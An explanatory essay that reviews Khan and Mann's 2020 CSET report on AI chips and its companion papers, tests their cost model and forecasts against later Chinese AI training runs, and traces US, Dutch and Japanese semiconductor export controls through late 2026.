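# Khan and Mann's 2020 "AI Chips" report and its forecasts on export controls

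## What did the 2020 report argue?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published Saif M. Khan and Alexander Mann's report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* in April 2020. Khan and Mann argued that advanced AI needs chips that are both specialised for AI and made with the newest manufacturing technology. They argued that only the United States and a few allied democracies could make such chips, which gave those governments an opportunity to influence who builds advanced AI.

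The report was the technical part of a larger piece of work. Between December 2019 and April 2020 Khan, Mann and Carrick Flynn, who also wrote for CSET, produced five papers between them. Mann's name is on only one. The other four are these:

- December 2019: Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, looked for the point in the supply chain where China depended most on foreign firms, and settled on the machines that print circuits onto silicon.
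- February 2020: Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, went through software, algorithms, data, chips and chipmaking tools, asking which of them an export control could hold back. (An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send something abroad.)
- April 2020: Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, condensed the technical report into two pages for policymakers.
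- April 2020: Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, made the policy case in a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

The practical question behind all five was which part of AI a government can control at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directed the US Department of Commerce to consider controls on emerging technologies. According to Flynn, the department then gave notice that AI was among the candidates. In January 2020 the Trump administration announced new controls on AI software. According to Bown (2020), an American company would for the first time need a special licence to sell satellite imagery software abroad.

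CSET thought software was mostly a poor target for export controls. Its director, Jason Matheny (2019), told the department that software is easy to steal or pass on and hard to define in law. Flynn added that companies give most general-purpose AI software away on purpose, and compared it to a machinist's shop in which others build specialised tools. Export controls already covered the narrow, militarily sensitive programs. Hardware was the remaining target, and chipmaking machines in particular are large, fragile and few, so a government can track them.

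### How a chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Its working parts are transistors, tiny switches that are either on (1) or off (0), and an advanced chip holds billions of them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides production into three stages. Engineers first design the circuit, using electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn an abstract plan into a physical blueprint. A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and encases the ones that work.

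The most important step in the fab for this story is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The fab develops the coating like photographic film, which leaves gaps in it, and then etches away the material beneath the gaps. The cycle repeats for each layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a chip. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and a higher yield means higher profits.

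Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning denser transistors. The newest node in April 2020 was 5 nm, which Khan and Flynn describe as the size of a transistor and the length a fingernail grows in five seconds, although by then the number was more a label than a measurement. The node a fab can reach depends heavily on the light its machines use. Khan explained in December 2019 that the most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, known as immersion tools, serve nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Making 5 nm chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than $100 million each.

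These papers define "state-of-the-art" differently. Khan's April brief uses it for any chip made at 16 nm or below, while Khan and Flynn's Brookings paper reserves it for 5 nm and calls the wider group "near-state-of-the-art". China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had just begun to make small numbers of chips at 14 nm. Those chips count as state-of-the-art in Khan's brief, but as half a decade behind the state of the art in the Brookings paper.

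### Who held each step in 2020

Khan split the supply chain into eight sectors, from basic research to distribution, and concluded that no country, including the United States, could make a leading AI chip entirely at home. The argument for export controls is based on design, fabs and tools.

US firms dominated both the design of AI chips and the software used to design them. The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022) names three US-based companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, as leaders of the market for this software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). Most chip designers own no fab. Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm pay a foundry, a company whose fabs make other firms' designs, because they expect higher margins from design than from manufacturing, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Khan and Mann judged Chinese designers of AI chips to be far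 behind and dependent on American software. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways* rated Chinese designs more highly, describing Huawei's AI chips as top of the line, but noted that a Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, still made them.

In fabs, rising costs had driven most companies out of the race. A fab at the newest node cost more than $10 billion, and a firm needed enormous sales to earn that back. Khan and Flynn counted the chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at each node as of 2019:

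| Node and below | Mass production began | All chipmakers | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 24 | 9 | 4 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

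The last three were TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, which already made 5 nm chips, and Intel, which hoped to within several years.

Chinese firms ran 15.2% of the world's fab capacity measured in wafers, but only 3% measured in transistors, because older fabs put far fewer transistors on each wafer. Khan and Flynn preferred the second measure, which they called quality-adjusted capacity. At 16 nm and below, Taiwanese firms held 52.1% of it, South Korean firms 24.2%, American firms 19.1% and Chinese firms 1.1%. These figures are rough, since Khan and Flynn counted fabs still at the planning stage and assumed that every site works entirely at its smallest node. Even China's 1.1% is probably too high, because they thought much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity was aspirational.

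Just as few countries made the tools. Flynn gives the United States 47% of the market for chipmaking equipment, Japan 30% and the Netherlands 17%. Khan and Flynn put China's output at about 2%. Lithography was even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of EUV machines, and Japan's Nikon was its only rival in immersion tools. A step controlled by so few firms or countries is a chokepoint, because they can deny it to everyone else.

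Much of this description of the supply chain still holds. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips and that ASML's EUV machines are a main chokepoint. It also lists high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which was not a separate sector among Khan's eight.

### From Moore's law to export controls

Khan and Mann start with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held from the 1960s until the 2010s because engineers kept shrinking the transistors. By 2020 the smallest were a few atoms wide. Each doubling was taking longer, and the industry's spending on equipment and talent was growing at a rate Khan and Mann considered unsustainable. Companies kept paying because smaller transistors still ran faster, used less energy and left room on the chip for specialised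 circuits.

The slowdown particularly hurt the central processing unit (CPU), a chip that handles almost any task. Better CPUs had long brought in more buyers, and the larger market had paid for further improvements. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argued that this cycle was breaking down. While it lasted, a specialised chip was a poor investment, because next year's CPU would reduce its performance advantage and its maker had fewer customers to cover the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a fast lane of applications with powerful specialised processors and a slow lane of applications without them.

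Slower CPU progress favours specialised chips because their lead lasts longer. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as efficient as the best CPU. CPUs would catch up in under seven years if their efficiency doubled every two years, but would take about thirteen if it doubled every four. Khan and Mann make a similar comparison for a chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU, and equate the gain with 26 years of CPU progress, which implies a doubling every 2.6 years.

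Khan and Mann argue that specialised chips can be so far ahead with the same transistors because AI calculations are unusually uniform. A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, repeats the same simple operations an enormous number of times, and most of them do not depend on one another's results. An AI chip can therefore do many at once, where a CPU works largely in sequence. The network also still works with less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors per calculation, so the chip can fit more calculating units. Because fetching data from memory takes time, some designs store an entire AI algorithm on the chip itself. Programming languages built for AI also translate code efficiently into instructions for that particular hardware. These specialisations make AI chips perform poorly on everything else.

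Khan and Mann count three types of processor as AI chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, were mostly used to train AI systems on data. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits customers can rearrange after purchase, were mostly used for inference, which means running a trained system. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have a fixed design for one kind of work and can be built for either training or inference.

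Khan and Mann argued that working at the frontier of AI was "virtually impossible" without chips that were both designed for AI and made at the newest nodes. An AI chip from an old node has larger, slower transistors that use more power, and over months of heavy use the electricity bill far exceeds what the buyer saved on the chip. Khan and Mann estimated that doing the same AI work on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more.

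A few democracies held the fabs, the design software and the chipmaking tools, so by acting together they could influence who got the chips. The policy argument depends on both this control of supply and the technical claim that newer chips have a large cost advantage. If developers can do frontier work on older chips at a bearable price, it matters much less who owns the newest fabs. Other countries also lose their leverage if China can make advanced chips for itself. The technical claim is about cost and speed. It doesn't imply that the work is physically impossible on worse hardware, and a government may be willing to pay a price that would ruin a company.

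### What the report leaves out

Khan and Mann spend most of their pages on the technical half. They say they do not focus on the details of the supply chain or on the best targets within it for export controls, and refer readers to Khan's December 2019 brief and forthcoming CSET work for those topics. CSET later published that work in papers such as *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Khan and Mann also warn that the allied advantages "could disappear", especially given China's efforts to build its own advanced chip industry.

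That warning is about as close as the summary of their argument comes to predicting what China would do. It is hard to score because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. The firmer claims, about what China would be able to build and what would happen if the allies cut off its supplies, are in the companion papers, so checking only the technical report would miss nearly all of them. Mann co-wrote none of the companion papers, so a check of the whole group has to track who wrote each one.

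Khan made both unconditional and conditional forecasts about Chinese chipmaking. In December 2019, he judged that China would likely depend on American and allied chipmaking tools for at least another decade, a forecast that can be checked by waiting. Khan and Flynn's forecast was conditional: if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to supply their chipmaking tools, China would have almost no chance of building advanced fabs or keeping them running.

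Khan and Flynn's forecast is conditional on the three countries denying China the tools, so only a denial can test it. If the countries had kept selling and China had built those fabs, the forecast would not have been refuted, and Khan and Flynn allowed that China might succeed in that case. The terms of the denial also matter. In their scenario, the machines already in China wear out because foreign suppliers stop repairing them and Chinese companies cannot keep them running over the long term. A ban on new sales that still allows repairs only partly meets the condition. If a Chinese fab made an advanced chip under such a ban, that would be evidence against the forecast, but weaker evidence than if it made the same chip after a complete cut-off.

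## Do AI developers need leading-edge chips as much as the report said?

Frontier developers need large numbers of modern AI chips, but Khan and Mann's own cost figures don't show that they need the newest node. By those figures, a 7 nm chip costs only slightly more to own than a 5 nm chip. The chips that cost much more were already about ten years old in 2020.

Khan's April brief estimated that, over a typical three-year life, a chip made with state-of-the-art technology is at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar chip made with old technology. For training, a design specialised for AI adds a further gain of 10 to 1,000 times over a general-purpose chip. Khan multiplied the two to get a combined gain of 100 to 10,000 times. Gains of that size matter because computing is a large part of a developer's costs. According to Khan, it made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017.

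The combined figure compares a new AI chip with an old CPU. A country that can design AI chips but can't make them at the newest nodes loses only the factor of 10 that comes from newer nodes. China is roughly in that position, so that is the relevant factor.

### The cost model

Khan and Mann's technical report models one imaginary chip. 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* describes it as a 5 nm chip the size of Nvidia's P100, a GPU from 2016, with an area of 610 mm² and 90.7 billion transistors. The transistor count stays the same at every node, so the chip gets larger as the node gets older. The model then builds up the cost in steps:

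1. Khan and Mann took the initial investment and capacity of 23 TSMC fab sites and fitted a trend. A 5 nm fab came out at $16,746 of investment for each wafer it can process in a year, and a 7 nm fab at $14,267.
2. They assumed that a fab loses 25.29% of its remaining value each year. A new 5 nm fab therefore uses up $4,235 of capital per wafer in 2020. The 7 nm fabs dated from 2018 and had already lost about a third of their value, so they use up only $2,330.
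3. Depreciation made up 24.93% of TSMC's revenue between 2004 and 2018. Dividing by that share gives the price a foundry charges for a wafer: $16,988 at 5 nm and $9,346 at 7 nm.
4. Dividing by the number of chips on a wafer gives $238 per chip at 5 nm and $233 at 7 nm.
5. Design, packaging and testing add about $190 per chip at either node.
6. Electricity adds $194 a year at 5 nm and $242 at 7 nm.

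Adding three years of electricity to the cost of production gives these totals:

| Node | Foundry price per chip | Full production cost | Electricity per year | Three-year total | Relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $2,433 | $3,877 | $9,667 | $32,878 | 33 |
| 40 nm | $713 | $1,152 | $3,867 | $12,753 | 13 |
| 28 nm | $453 | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 | 7.6 |
| 16/12 nm | $331 | $577 | $622 | $2,443 | 2.4 |
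| 7 nm | $233 | $421 | $242 | $1,147 | 1.1 |
| 5 nm | $238 | $426 | $194 | $1,008 | 1 |

Khan's brief doesn't specify which old node the factor of 10 is based on. In the model, the penalty passes a factor of 10 somewhere between the 28 nm and 40 nm nodes, which TSMC introduced around 2011 and 2009, respectively. Most of the penalty comes from electricity.

The comparison between 7 nm and 5 nm matters most for export controls, because 7 nm is about as far as a fab can comfortably get without EUV machines. The prices imply about 71 chips from a 5 nm wafer and about 40 from a 7 nm wafer. The 7 nm wafer is so much cheaper that its chips still cost $5 less each. (At 7 nm the chip would cover roughly 1,090 mm², more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a real designer would split it in two and package the halves together.)

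Suppose only half as many of a fab's 7 nm chips work. Each wafer then yields 20 working chips, and the price of each rises to about $466. The three-year total becomes about $1,380, which is 37% more than at 5 nm but still an amount a company could afford.

Low yield does more damage to quantity. With a fixed set of machines, half the yield means half as many working chips, and a fab can't make up the difference by spending more if nobody will sell it more machines. The model leaves out this loss because it assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at the calculated price.

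### Were the wafer prices right?

After several news outlets reported the wafer prices in autumn 2020, Scotten Jones responded with *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020), which concluded that the prices were not very accurate. Jones's company sells rival cost models, so he had a commercial interest, but he also showed that his own calculations closely matched TSMC's reported spending and depreciation.

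Jones objected to the model's depreciation rate, which he said made no sense. TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten. By 2020 a 90 nm fab had nothing left to write off, and a new 5 nm fab was depreciating at somewhat less than 20% a year, not the model's 25%. He also objected that the model uses the same cost shares and profit margin at every node. When a foundry finishes paying for its equipment, it keeps much of the saving, so it earns higher margins on old nodes than on new ones. He found that the model's prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, although not by an order of magnitude.

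Both errors make older nodes look better than they are. Correcting them makes 90 nm chips look even worse, which supports Khan and Mann's general claim. It also makes 5 nm look better against 7 nm, so the criticism does affect the worked example. In the model, 7 nm wafers are cheap largely because the 7 nm fabs have already lost a third of their value. If fabs at both nodes instead lose the same share of their original cost each year, as under TSMC's method, a 7 nm chip costs about 50% more than a 5 nm one. Lowering the 5 nm price to match that ratio raises the three-year penalty for 7 nm from 14% to about 24%.

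Other estimates of the 5 nm price differ. An engineer writing for EmbeddedRelated divided TSMC's 5 nm revenue in early 2022 by a press report of its shipments and got about $8,300 per wafer, half the model's figure. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $10,000 for 7 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm, very close to the model. But it takes those prices from Tom's Hardware, which had reported the model's figures in 2020, so they may not be independent of the model. Even if a 5 nm wafer costs $8,300 and the 7 nm price is unchanged, the three-year penalty for 7 nm stays below a third.

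### What the model leaves out

The wafer price matters less than this dispute suggests, because it is a small part of what developers pay. The P100 launched at $5,700, according to Epoch AI, while the chip in Khan and Mann's model costs a few hundred dollars to produce. Their model leaves out the designer's profit and the servers and networks that AI chips need.

Leaving these out exaggerates electricity's share of the cost. In the model, electricity is more than half of the three-year cost of a 5 nm chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that energy averaged 9% of the hardware and energy cost of training frontier models, with 44% going to AI chips, 29% to other server parts and 17% to the network connecting the servers. According to 3DTested's figures, a 5 nm chip uses about 30% less power than a 7 nm chip at the same speed, so the 7 nm chip uses about 43%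 more. If energy is 9% of the cost, that adds only 4% to the total.

The same correction doesn't make very old chips competitive. Only about three of the model's chips would fit on a 40 nm wafer. A developer would have to split the work of each one across at least sixteen real chips, then pay for the boards, memory and cabling to connect them. A factor of 10 is still believable for chips that old, but now more because of the amount of hardware than the electricity bill.

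The processor, the part of an AI chip that depends on the newest node, has also become a modest share of the chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that processors accounted for 13–14% of spending on AI chip components in 2024 and 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. If half of the processors failed, component spending would rise by only about 14%. A country with poor fabs but plenty of memory would therefore be better off than the 2020 model implies, and a country short of memory would be worse off.

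AI chips seem to have improved more through design changes than through smaller transistors. Nvidia's GB300, sold in 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of the 16 nm P100 at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times the performance per dollar by Epoch AI's calculation. In the model, the whole move from 16 nm to 5 nm accounts for only a factor of 2.4. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the model includes electricity costs and Epoch AI uses purchase prices, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the gain came from other changes, such as less precise arithmetic and larger packages. Chinese designers can make many of those changes at 7 nm.

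### Is frontier work "virtually impossible" without them?

Khan and Mann apply the phrase "virtually impossible" to running AI systems as well as training them. According to CSET's *AI Chips*, inference on less advanced or less specialised chips could take orders of magnitude longer.

Whether later events contradict this claim depends on what counts as state of the art. Khan's brief draws the line at 16 nm, so a 7 nm chip qualifies. Khan and Mann seem to have had a similar line in mind, because they credited a Chinese firm, evidently SMIC, with a small amount of comparable capacity. By that standard, a Chinese company that trains a strong model on 7 nm chips is using state-of-the-art chips, so its success does not contradict the claim. A frontier model trained on CPUs or 28 nm chips would, but no developer has announced one.

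The claim that AI developers need leading-edge chips is much bolder if "leading-edge" means only the newest node. That version is also more useful to a government that hopes to hold China at 7 nm, and the Chinese training runs are a fair test of it.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models surprised American investors in January 2025, used leading-edge chips, so its success doesn't show that AI developers can do without them. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in a little under two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The H800 is a leading-edge chip that TSMC made with 5 nm-class technology. To satisfy American export rules,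 Nvidia slowed only its connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow connections by, among other things, reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Their work shows how much a good team can do with a few thousand modern chips.

Huawei's Ascend chips, which are 7 nm-class, are better evidence. In May 2025 Huawei researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them, at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Huawei had a strong incentive to make its own hardware work, though, and other developers found it harder. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while keeping Ascend for inference. A model of wafer and electricity costs leaves out unstable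 hardware and immature software, which can delay a developer by months.

By 2026 companies other than Huawei had trained large models on Chinese-designed chips. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trained Xing 4.1 on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained LongCat 2.0 on about 50,000 domestic AI chips. Meituan's run was larger, but it is weaker evidence about nodes, because "domestic" describes who designed a chip, not where or at what node a fab made it. Together the two runs make it hard to argue that large-scale training requires 5 nm chips.

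### Too few chips

Chinese developers complain mostly about having too few chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that Chinese technology firms repeatedly named the chip shortage as their greatest bottleneck.

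Complaints like these are weak evidence by themselves, because chips are scarce across the industry and American companies complain too. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the company "supply constrained". It also reports that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits at busy hours, and that renting an H100, a chip Nvidia began selling in volume in 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

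IFP estimated that the United States already had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025. It also estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if no American AI chips reached China by export or smuggling. That range is best read as an upper limit, because some chips did reach China and IFP was arguing against selling China more advanced chips.

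The gap between the models is much smaller. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI has also estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a fivefold shortage of chips would, very roughly, put a developer a year behind. Chinese developers trailed by somewhat less than that, perhaps because they could learn from published methods and the outputs of American models.

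A lag of seven months is a real disadvantage, and it fits a shortage of chips much better than it fits a tenfold penalty on every calculation. If 7 nm chips are good enough to train on, export controls have to limit how many of them Chinese fabs can make and how many foreign AI chips Chinese companies can buy, as well as keep China away from 5 nm.

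## How closely did export controls follow the authors' advice, and what part did Khan play?

Governments adopted most of the tool controls that Khan and Flynn recommended, but they acted late and left gaps. The United States went against Khan and Flynn's advice in 2022 by cutting off AI chips without waiting for the tool controls to work. Khan was almost certainly working in the White House by then, and he helped design the policy.

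### Tools before chips

Khan and Flynn gave the highest priority to EUV and immersion lithography machines, which are used for chips at 45 nm or below. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already required licences for these machines but usually granted them, and the wording of the rules did not cover the more advanced immersion models. Khan and Flynn wanted the three countries to close that loophole and refuse licences by default, as Khan had proposed in December 2019. Their next priority was other tools made in only a few countries.

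Their advice on chips was much more permissive. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes but refuse sales to its military and surveillance agencies. Flynn wrote that AI chips were "not yet a promising target" for wider controls. Note 46 of the Brookings paper says chip controls "may be inadvisable" until strict tool controls have limited China's fab capacity.

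The reason for this order was import substitution. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones instead, and that money pays for the engineers and experience that Chinese chipmakers lack. In a longer paper that CSET published in January 2021, Khan put private Chinese spending on American and allied chips at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion in state subsidies for China's own industry. If Chinese fabs can't buy tools, they can't expand to meet the extra demand, so a chip ban helps Chinese chipmakers less.

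Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After American export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, the builders used a Chinese-designed chip, possibly made with imported tools. TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Flynn dates the ban to 2016, but it came in 2015, and TaihuLight already led the world ranking in June 2016. A new processor usually takes several years to design, so work on the Chinese chip was probably well under way before the ban. The ban may have brought the chip customers, but this example is weak evidence that a ban can create a chip industry.

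Khan and Flynn cited the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua as evidence that tool controls are harder to get around. In 2018 the United States imposed strict controls on the company while it was equipping a new $6 billion fab. American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their support staff, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations. But this was one new fab taken by surprise, and an entire industry with years of warning might cope better.

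By January 2021 Khan had become more flexible about the 45 nm threshold. He called it the boldest option and thought 28 nm or 16 nm would be more sustainable. A lower threshold would also cost toolmakers less. Khan projected that China would spend $9.6 billion in 2021 on tools for 45 nm and below, but only $1.1 billion on tools for 16 nm and below. He still wanted chip exports "broadly permitted" for civilian use, and he wrote that all producing countries should apply a control together or not at all.

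### What governments did

The table compares the main export control steps with Khan and Mann's advice. The entries up to August 2025 draw mostly on The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and the later ones on Lawfare and a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

| Date | Measure | Compared with the advice |
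|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands declines to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China | Matched, but preceded most of the papers |
| 2020 | The United States stops foreign fabs from making chips for Huawei with American technology | Partly matched: it targeted one user, but came before strict tool controls |
| December 2020 | The United States adds SMIC to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Partly matched: it restricted tools, but alone and with many licences |
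| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts AI chips, chipmaking tools and work by US persons at advanced Chinese fabs | Matched on tools, went against the advice on chips |
| July and September 2023 | Japanese and then Dutch tool controls take effect | Matched, but late and incomplete |
| October 2023 | The United States bans Nvidia's A800 and H800 and covers Chinese companies' overseas sites | Went further against the advice on chips |
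| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made tools, exempting Japan and the Netherlands | Matched on tools, but late |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips | Went against the advice |
| April to August 2025 | The United States bans Nvidia's H20, then allows it in return for 15% of the revenue | The ban went against the advice; the reversal moved back towards it |
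| December 2025 | The United States says it will allow sales of the much stronger H200 | Closer to the advice on chips, but with tool controls still incomplete |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese use of AI chips in other countries' data centres | Matched Khan's January 2021 paper, almost six years later |

The Dutch decision on EUV owed more to pressure from the Trump administration than to CSET, which published its first paper on the subject only in December 2019. The measures against Huawei were more of an experiment. Blacklisting Huawei in 2019 had achieved little, because companies said that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC complied, and Khan judged the method effective.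 He described the controls on SMIC as "unilateral and permissive".

The October 2022 rule is the most important test of the advice. According to The Wire China, Biden's officials had instructions to work on chipmaking tools as early as the presidential transition, and AI chips were an extension of that plan. The original order of priorities therefore resembled that of the 2020 papers. The final rule covered tools and chips at once, with a presumption that the government would refuse licences.

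The rule's controls on tools were closer to Khan's 2021 paper than to the Brookings paper, because the threshold for processors was 16 or 14 nm rather than 45 nm. This threshold is harder to enforce because the same immersion machines work for nodes on both sides of it, so a government that allows sales for older nodes has to know how buyers use the machines. Khan thought the risk of diversion was low, because the machines are large and delicate and their makers usually help to install them. The rule also required US persons, meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting production at advanced Chinese fabs, so any of these fabs could lose American support, as Fujian Jinhua had.

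The United States doesn't make immersion machines, however, so it couldn't cut off the most important tools by itself. Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American rule, and the Dutch controls took effect eleven months after it. The American chip restrictions therefore came before the controls on the machines that Khan and Flynn ranked first, which reversed their order.

The United States acted before its allies partly because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100. Officials wanted controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it, and talks with the allies were moving slowly. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said the United States had gone first to show that it had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same phrase in January 2021 to argue that controlling American tools would encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. The phrase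 is too common to show that Estevez got the idea from Khan, but the tactic did help. Talks sped up, and the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join by the end of January 2023.

Dutch and Japanese controls never matched the American rules completely. The three governments disagreed about which tools and companies to cover, and about whether their nationals could service machines already in China. In testimony to Congress, Ball (2025), a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, described "large gaps" in the tool controls and said these gaps had helped China's chipmakers advance. In November 2026 senators were still considering a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

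A change of aim also helps to explain the ban on chips. Khan and Flynn wanted China to remain a customer so that the democracies could threaten to cut off dangerous users. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. Selling AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies helps to keep China as a customer but makes that lead harder to keep.

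By 2025 opponents of strict chip controls were making an argument much like Flynn's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, attributes the argument to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others, who held that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and that sales would keep China dependent on American computing. Flynn had also called for denying China nearly all chipmaking tools, but the Trump administration resumed chip sales without doing so. Critics also doubted that the chips would stay in civilian hands. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

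The administration also used export controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some sales. In his 2021 paper, Khan had suggested offering looser controls in negotiations over Chinese subsidies, although he opposed using controls for purely economic ends.

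### How chips still reached Chinese developers

Nvidia used the first gap in the controls by designing chips just below the legal limits. In China, it replaced the banned A100 and H100 with the A800 and H800, which it could sell until October 2023, and later offered the H20. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

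Smuggling was a second gap. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but The Wire China reported growing evidence of it. The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November.

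Chinese companies could also rent the chips without importing them. Khan had warned in January 2021 that cloud computing would provide a "backdoor", and proposed that providers check the identity of large customers. The United States issued a rule to address this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

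The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, so a cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would be well above it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

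In early December 2026, the United States still banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China but licensed the H200. Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it found that restricted chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Rhodium Group's scenarios show why the tool controls still matter. If the United States strictly enforces its chip controls and withdraws the H200 licences, Rhodium estimates that American computing power in 2030 will be 17 times what is available to Chinese companies if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. If the United States instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio is 3 with fast Chinese growth and 5 with slow growth, the same as under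 strict controls with fast growth.

### Khan's part in the policy

Khan was still outside government when the Trump administration acted against Huawei and SMIC in 2020. By 2021 he had joined the Biden administration, along with Jason Matheny and other former CSET staff. The Wire China says he "helped design the Biden controls". It doesn't credit him with any particular provision, and reports that several former officials saw Tarun Chhabra, another CSET alumnus, as a key architect.

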